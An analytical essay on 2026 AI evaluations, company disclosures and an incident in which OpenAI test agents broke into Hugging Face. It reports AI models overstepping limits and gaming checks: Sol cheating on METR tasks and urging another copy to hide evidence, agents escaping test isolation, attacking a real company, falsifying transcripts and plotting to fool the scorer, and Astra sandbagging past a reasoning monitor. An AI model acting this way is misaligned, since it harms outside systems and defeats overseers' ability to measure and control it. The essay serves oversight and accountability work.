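In autonomy evaluations, testers can usually check directly whether a model's work succeeds, because the model can write a program or run an AI experiment from start to finish on a computer. Biology testers have to infer from a model's answers what someone could do with them in a laboratory. Autonomy testers still have to decide what counts as success, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that decision changed the main result by a factor of more than 20.

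### How METR computes a time horizon

METR usually reports a model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, as it did for o3, but it can also compute one for other rates. The horizon is measured by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks, and the model may finish them much sooner.

METR developed the measure because models kept becoming too capable for the available tests, and nobody could compare scores on a new test with scores on an old one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how the original study put three different sets of tasks on one scale by timing human experts. The shortest tasks were 66 fragments of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the longest were research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

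METR then gives the model the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b describes how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so METR can read the horizon off the curve where it crosses 50%.

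Claude Opus 4.5, which METR tested in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points imply a b of about 0.58, so the model would complete roughly 70% of one-hour tasks and 30% of twenty-hour tasks. The 80% figure would therefore matter much more to someone who needs dependable work from a model.

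### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested Sol before its release in June 2026. OpenAI gave it the final version of the model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. This was better access than METR had for o3 in 2025, when it worked with earlier checkpoints.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same supporting software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade its final submission. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

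METR normally marks such attempts as failures. It also worked out what would happen if it discarded them or accepted them as successes.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – |

To see how this spread can arise, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the tester discards those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's 50% horizon in the first case but within it in the other two.

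None of the three ways of scoring cheating is clearly right. Counting every cheat as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, though the ability to find a hidden flaw in a test should itself worry safety testers. Discarding the cheats left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

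METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measure of what Sol could do. The standard figure corresponds to about a day and a half of a skilled person's work, and the highest to almost seven working weeks. If OpenAI or METR had published only one of these, it would have looked like a precise measurement. METR added that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have found a different rate in the same model.

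METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That is a reasonable basis, but it means that the time-horizon test did not establish whether Sol was that capable, which is what readers would most want to learn from it.

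At the top of its post, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and said it had not changed any conclusion or softened its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. That warning may apply to the post's most important conclusion, the one about self-improvement, because METR used OpenAI's own scores to reach it.

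### Long tasks and models that recognise a test

Even if Sol had not cheated, METR would have had trouble measuring it because METR's test contains few tasks that are long enough. To time a forty-hour task, a tester has to find several skilled people who can each spend about a week on it. With so few long tasks, one more success or failure can change the estimate a great deal. If a model solves nearly every task in the set, METR has to extrapolate to task lengths it never tested.

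The problem had already appeared with Opus 4.5, for which the upper end of the range was above 20 hours. METR thought this probably reflected limited data. For Sol, the standard interval runs from most of a working day to a full working week. With cheating discarded, the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work, a figure that is useful only as a sign that the test provided too little evidence to set a meaningful limit.

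Testers also have to consider evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises it is being tested might behave better than in ordinary use, or it might sandbag. METR observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment and showing considerable awareness of its situation. These observations don't establish that Sol changed its behaviour as a result, but they make it harder to assume that it behaves the same way outside the test.

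Reading a model's written reasoning can help. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that found many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR had also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about whether the results could be misleading. Reading the reasoning works only as long as it reveals what the model is doing. When OpenAI later instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag without being detected, a monitor that read its reasoning missed most of the sandbagged answers.

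METR found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and had told METR about it, so METR thought OpenAI would probably notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. In one of the reported incidents, a copy of the model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence. If the next model has a clean record, it might have become better behaved, or it might have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, an evaluator can't tell which from a traditional pre-release test, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

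### How much of Anthropic's research Claude does

This kind of access is even more important for AI research itself. Safety frameworks are concerned with whether AI is already speeding up the development of more capable AI, and long software tasks are only a proxy for that. If AI is speeding up its own development, dangerous capabilities could arrive before the company or anyone else has prepared for them, and almost all the evidence is inside the companies.

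In September 2026, Anthropic published its own measure, reporting that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with under 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models rated Claude's contributions. These ratings may be too generous, and outsiders can't check them because Anthropic's underlying work isn't available to them.

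The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude had taken over 26% of the work, done it instantly and contributed nothing else, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, and the research would go about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps people with work they lead, which could speed up research without raising its share much. Claude could also lead a lot of work that made little difference to the next model.

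METR tried to measure the speed directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether something would soon stop it. The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

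METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and records of how much code people and AI agents had written. It interviewed about 15 staff. Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in the subject met the evaluators frequently and helped with the analysis. According to METR, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information.

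METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

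Other reasonable analysis methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only part of the uncertainty, because other methods can give results below it.

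The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. An outsider who plotted only public models would have seen less acceleration.

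### What caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. If the 80% refers to the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without help from AI.

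Staff gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into them. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may also spend most of the day waiting for experiments, in which case the company speeds up far less.

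Researchers disagree about how much a gain in staff productivity speeds up overall progress. Anthropic had argued that doubling its overall progress would require roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this to mean a gain of about 40-fold and guessed that speeding up people's work 5-fold would be enough. Its reading of a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave about 8-fold. If staff were 12 times as productive, progress would fall well short of doubling by Anthropic's conversion but would more than double by the other two. This disagreement is a good reason to measure the models' progress instead of asking staff how productive they feel.

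METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in May, when it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to the size and wording of a staff survey, and to an argument that overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it.

Most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment accepted the figure of about two. METR might have overestimated the acceleration because AECI favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, or because Anthropic's earlier progress had been unusually slow. It might have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates had recently risen again. METR saw no evidence of an obstacle that would halt progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

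thezvi thought a simple extrapolation would put AI that fully develops its own successors less than a year away. METR's public evidence doesn't support that kind of precision. It covers about one year of faster growth, in one company, with an uncertain cause.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and state whether its findings depended on that material. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

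METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

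The argument is serious because a research method that doubled one company's progress could do the same for a less careful competitor. It also means that the company will often be least willing to publish its strongest evidence. Anthropic had already faced this problem when it attributed a jump in the abilities of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to human research. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company describing its interviews with the people involved as its most direct evidence and the evidence it could least substantiate publicly. Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail.

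A second independent group could check METR's reasoning without making the methods public. thezvi proposed that Congress subpoena the full report.

A report without redactions isn't necessarily more informative. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their whole review, though it removed nothing. But these METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team spent 11 weeks with raw data. The November team had stronger rights to publish its conclusions and also knew far more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

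### A disagreement over a factor of two

Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that, by the time it reaches this threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

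In a public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though still by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with the private version, which METR also saw. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

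Nobody can measure research progress accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In the public version, Anthropic reported which side of the threshold its best guess fell on, but not how close it was. Its reason for secrecy hardly applies here, because admitting that it may have passed the threshold wouldn't teach a competitor how to train a model.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

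Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Days earlier, Anthropic had written in a filing for its planned sale of shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Both positions are compatible with METR's public findings. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns overall capabilities. METR also compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and a company that had once sustained a faster rate would need faster progress to reach the threshold. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by publishing its exact baseline and its current estimate with a range.

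### Four companies in one report

METR had piloted a broader kind of assessment earlier in the year. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to examine whole companies instead of individual models, and to combine the results to describe the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Each company let METR use its most capable internal model or models and see their raw reasoning. METR also collected non-public information, partly through a questionnaire, on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. OpenAI later updated some of its questionnaire answers for the evaluation of Sol.

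In the report, METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR staff also spent several weeks testing the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents, and found new weaknesses in both.

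The companies had no right to approve the public report, a better arrangement than the one METR later accepted for Sol. They could still influence it by redacting or anonymising their own information. Any of them could also have withdrawn without a public announcement before approving its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left.

METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. This is more reassuring than its statement with the November assessment, but METR alone decided which redactions were important. METR acknowledged that companies had removed interesting supporting details without a note in the text. It had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

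METR said it made these choices partly because it needs good working relationships with the companies. METR says it takes no payment for such work and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before August 2026, so it needs the companies for access far more than for money. A company that disliked a report could decline to take part in the next one.

### Models that only staff can use

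Employees may use a model for months before the company publishes its system card, with fewer restrictions and with access to the company's own code. METR's work at Anthropic adds to METR's older argument for earlier testing, because an unreleased model can already be helping to build its successor. If Anthropic decides never to release the model, a rule that requires a report only at release would never apply to it.

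Steven Adler complained about untested internal models, but outsiders also know little about automated research. According to *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, evidence on this research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and the first transparency laws don't focus on it. METR wants independent assessments of internal AI use to become regular practice across the industry. In October 2026, it published a proposal on what the public should learn, including how much AI was accelerating a company's work and whether the company's agents could do serious harm unnoticed.

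The companies have partly accepted the case for disclosure. Anthropic's periodic risk reports cover internal models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, who had at first doubted the reports' value, praised the August edition for revealing alarming information that Anthropic did not have to publish. In October, Anthropic also gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. But Anthropic resists publishing the causes of its progress, for the reasons McCandlish gave.

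OpenAI has begun to publish data on the pace of its own progress. In November 2026, it released figures on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text during the first stage of training. In a note on 24 November, METR reported that this loss had fallen several times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, and discussed how to interpret the change and what further data would help.

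## Cybersecurity: the break-in at Hugging Face during an OpenAI test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. In a cybersecurity test, the model attacks a target, and if it gets outside the test, it may attack a real system. Biology tests carry little danger of this kind, because the model only answers questions or produces designs.

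### Testing with the safeguards off

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. Each target contains a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which the agent has to retrieve to prove it succeeded.

OpenAI runs this test without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, so that refusals don't hide the model's skill. It also lets some agents reason for far longer than a customer's agent could. In July, the agents lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that help keep customers' agents within their task. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, restoring the instructions and software that customers get could reduce the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task by more than 99%.

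This suggests that instructing the model to stay within the task could be a partial remedy. A test of maximum skill needs a model that doesn't refuse, but it may still allow such instructions. The remedy would work only if the instructions left the model's score roughly unchanged, which OpenAI could measure and publish.

ExploitGym also contained 198 tasks (22% of the total) that no OpenAI model had ever solved and that may have no solution. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% came from this group. Agents that found no honest solution kept looking for another way. Such tasks also distort the score. If all 198 are impossible, a perfect hacker would get only 78%, and a reader who didn't know this would underestimate a model that scored close to that.

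### What OpenAI published about Astra's hacking ability

OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity seven weeks after the break-in. It published the test scores and its main reasoning, but withheld the attacks, the names of the programs in one internal test, and the full version of its safeguards report.

Secrecy about the programs is easy to defend only until their developers have fixed the flaws. After that, OpenAI could name the programs, and the developers could confirm that the attacks had worked.

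The safeguards are harder for outsiders to judge from a summary. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company now requires monitors to read the written reasoning of Astra-class models whenever the models use tools. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tests had found a substantial decline in how much Astra's reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour. Readers therefore need to know how often the monitors miss problems, and that rate could be very different for accidental mistakes and deliberate concealment.

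The public has much less information about the model that drove most of the break-in. OpenAI describes it as a research model that only a small number of staff used, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI never intended to release it. The model's agents exploited previously unknown flaws and attacked a real company with no human directing them. This matches much of the Critical definition, but the model may still have fallen short because the definition requires success against many well-defended systems. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI mentions critical cyber capabilities only in connection with Astra-class models.

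### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face itself detected and contained the attack. It publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It knew an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, but not whose agent it was. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

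The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet suspect its own agents. On 19 July, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. It had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July.

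OpenAI came forward a day after it connected its agents to the break-in, which is hard to fault. But the agents had started breaking into Hugging Face ten days earlier, and for most of that time OpenAI did not know they were attacking anyone. Hugging Face also had a clue that might have led it to OpenAI without help. So the quick admission is only weak evidence that OpenAI would have disclosed an attack nobody else had noticed.

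The company had been given several chances to notice sooner, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. OpenAI's technical report includes these:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reach the internet when they were not supposed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not have to stop.
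- On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service that the agents used. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

The leaders who handled the July problem did not understand what the message board meant. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Stopping the run on 27 June would have given OpenAI two weeks to investigate before the attack on Hugging Face, although it might still have restarted the tests too soon.

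OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this list, since the list makes the company look worse. OpenAI also claims that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had studied the incident closely before making this claim, and a monitor may do much worse on behaviour nobody has seen before.

### Two reports on the same incident

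OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published a 91-page report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Fortune, 2026). The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data and run more experiments.

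OpenAI could draw on its own network records, its training data and information from Hugging Face. The outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later added a set selected by a simple search for use of the message board, which made the sample less likely to be misleading.

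The investigators could not query the research model. OpenAI had cut off access to it and said that even its own researchers could not use it. This ruled out useful experiments that change one part of the agents' situation to see whether the agents still attack.

The three investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. They warned that AI agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Sol had also taken part in the incident, and Greenblatt (2026), a short summary of the report, estimates that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have helped check whether Sol was too lenient towards the agents.

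#### Numbers and motives

OpenAI's technical report gives more detail about the damage. The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

The reports differ more on motive. In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's later technical report also says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

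Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the flag. They set up joint projects to fool or tamper with that software, and the attack grew out of these projects. Its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked, and stealing answers was a secondary aim.

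OpenAI's shorter summary matches much of this. It adds that the company's version of the test did not run the check the agents were worried about, so they could have passed by submitting their flags, and the attack did not improve their scores.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A company could stop agents from stealing answers by keeping the answers out of their reach. That would not stop agents that already have an answer from disguising how they got it. OpenAI's plans partly address this second problem, since it is training models to report a broken task or stop safely when they can't solve it.

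The agents' reasoning also suggests that some of them recognised the attack as wrong. One paused because its instructions did not cover a real company's systems, and resumed after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Others declined to take part. The investigators could quote these passages only because OpenAI had let them see the raw reasoning. A list of the affected servers would not have shown that an agent could set aside its doubts because another agent told it to proceed.

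Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, mostly to test methods for deceiving the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people, but they could not rule out subtler falsifications. Investigators of a later incident may face agents that are better at falsifying transcripts.

#### What stayed out of the reports

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the outside report. It allowed the investigators to quote at most 30 passages of reasoning verbatim, although their private report had contained over 100, and it removed some figures about the length of the transcripts. The investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions apart from the omissions noted in the text.

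The limits on the investigation's scope probably kept more information from the public. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. This excluded the first warning in May and the events of 19 July, when agents running an unreleased model from the same family as Astra took administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research network. The investigators answered seven agreed questions about the agents, including one that OpenAI had added. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, or how well the company had investigated it.

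They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI and its lawyers. Readers therefore have good outside evidence about what the agents did in one week, but must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and did in the preceding two months.

According to The Decoder, METR had proposed that companies keep systematic records of such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. METR wanted these investigations to explain how an agent's motives had arisen in training. The August investigation could not examine that, but OpenAI published some findings of its own. It found, for example, that during training the research model had become more likely to probe its surroundings, and that OpenAI's scoring had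 sometimes rewarded it for this.

### How long other disclosures took

OpenAI's agents had also posted on a German wiki for software developers that had been almost inactive for a decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and published a report on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day.

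The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki and chosen not to disclose it. The company said the posts did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The second reason is weak, because if a company reports only the first example of each kind of misbehaviour, outsiders can't tell whether it happened once or every week.

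Other developers have had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) says that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three breaches that had happened during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late.

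The delays below run from the start of each event. A dash means that the date of discovery is unknown.

| Incident | Event | Discovery by the developer | First disclosure | Who disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | – | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI | About 11 months |
| OpenAI agents share task files on the public internet | April 2026 | – | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI | About 5 months |
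| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | – | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months |
| OpenAI agents post on the German wiki | Spring 2026 | Before the researchers' report | 4 September 2026 | Outside researchers | Several months |
| OpenAI agents use a message board in training | From 12 May 2026 | Late May 2026 | 5 August 2026 | OpenAI | 85 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 5 days |
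| OpenAI's role in that break-in | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | OpenAI | 10 days |

OpenAI disclosed fastest in the one case where the victim had already gone public. That fits the suspicion that outside pressure speeds up disclosure, but the Hugging Face break-in was also by far the most serious of OpenAI's cases in the table, which would make it more urgent to any company. The long delays don't prove concealment, because staff may have found an old incident only when they searched past records. A company could always publish the date of discovery along with the date of the event, so that readers can tell late discovery from late disclosure.

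### Gaps in the rules

These incidents happened before the models involved were due for release, or during tests of models that would never be released. A system card published on release day can describe such an incident only afterwards, too late to warn the company whose servers the agents are attacking. Warning that company in time requires a separate duty to report incidents as they happen.

No such duty applied across the industry. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. He said voluntary disclosure had its limits and wanted lawmakers to expand the existing laws. OpenAI said in September that the industry had no explicit standard for what developers should disclose about misbehaving models.

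Developers also decide for themselves how well to isolate a test. At OpenAI, the restrictions varied by workload, and some tests needed limited access to outside software. The company had tested and validated the isolation, but the agents got past it using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI has since required several independent layers of protection for high-risk work, so that a single failure should not let an agent out. A common standard could require this of every developer before it tests a model with safeguards off. It could also require someone outside the testing team to approve a restart after an incident like the one on 5 July.

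The outside checks depend on a few organisations. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra all include tests by Irregular, so a mistake in its methods could affect the evidence on all three models. METR evaluated Sol before its release, helped investigate Sol's part in the break-in, and was assessing Anthropic's research during the same month. Experience with several companies makes these groups better at the work, but few others could replace one that lost access or catch a problem it missed.

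### OpenAI's reporting framework and Anthropic's pause

OpenAI responded to the criticism over the wiki by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. It defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, so an incident no longer has to be a security breach to qualify. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

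Any OpenAI employee can flag an incident. Safety and alignment staff then investigate it and decide whether to make it public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publishing incidents. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. It sets no fixed deadline for large investigations, which include complex cases that affect other companies.

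According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said that the Hugging Face break-in would have counted as a large investigation. The framework's requirements are therefore loosest for the incidents that outsiders most urgently need to hear about. OpenAI took one day to publish its first statement on Hugging Face and another 36 days to publish its technical report. It could promise a short notice within a few days of discovering any serious incident and leave the date of the full report open, since a full investigation takes time.

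The framework also leaves the decision about disclosure with the company, which can refuse an employee's request. An employee whose request is refused faces much the same choice as the employees who signed the 2024 open letter. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. It is also working on proposals for reporting incidents to the US government.

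OpenAI published six reports with the framework. In one, it described 27 cases in which an unreleased model had altered the summaries it used to continue its work. The company warned that the reports don't show how often its models misbehave. To estimate how often this happened, a reader would need to know how many summaries OpenAI had checked.

Anthropic, by contrast, announced in a post on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Halting the tests protects other companies from a repeat of the breaches, but it also suspends an outside check on what Anthropic's models can do. If the company keeps developing its models during such a halt, its last outside results become increasingly out of date.

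#### Whether disclosure puts a company at a disadvantage

A company that reports an incident may attract investigations and bad publicity that a rival avoids by keeping quiet about a similar one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, so any one company's public record partly reflects how willing it is to disclose incidents. Readers who compare companies by counting published incidents could easily conclude, wrongly, that the most open developer is the most dangerous.

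Wijk and colleagues, who conducted the outside investigation, acknowledged that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting independent researchers in future, and that this concern had influenced some of their decisions while drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions, but the report's tone may be gentler as a result.

Staying quiet also harms a developer when someone else finds out, as OpenAI discovered with the wiki. Only companies that get caught suffer this harm, so a developer may still expect to do better by staying quiet. A legal duty to report would put every developer in the same position. OpenAI has moved some way towards accepting this. In *The AI policy window is open*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and promised to support state legislation until Congress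 acts.

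## The dismissed OpenAI researchers' letter and the New York testimony

About five weeks after the two reports on the Hugging Face break-in came out, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them had worked on the investigation. On 8 October 2026, they published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise of embedded evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let staff talk to outside safety organisations under clear rules.

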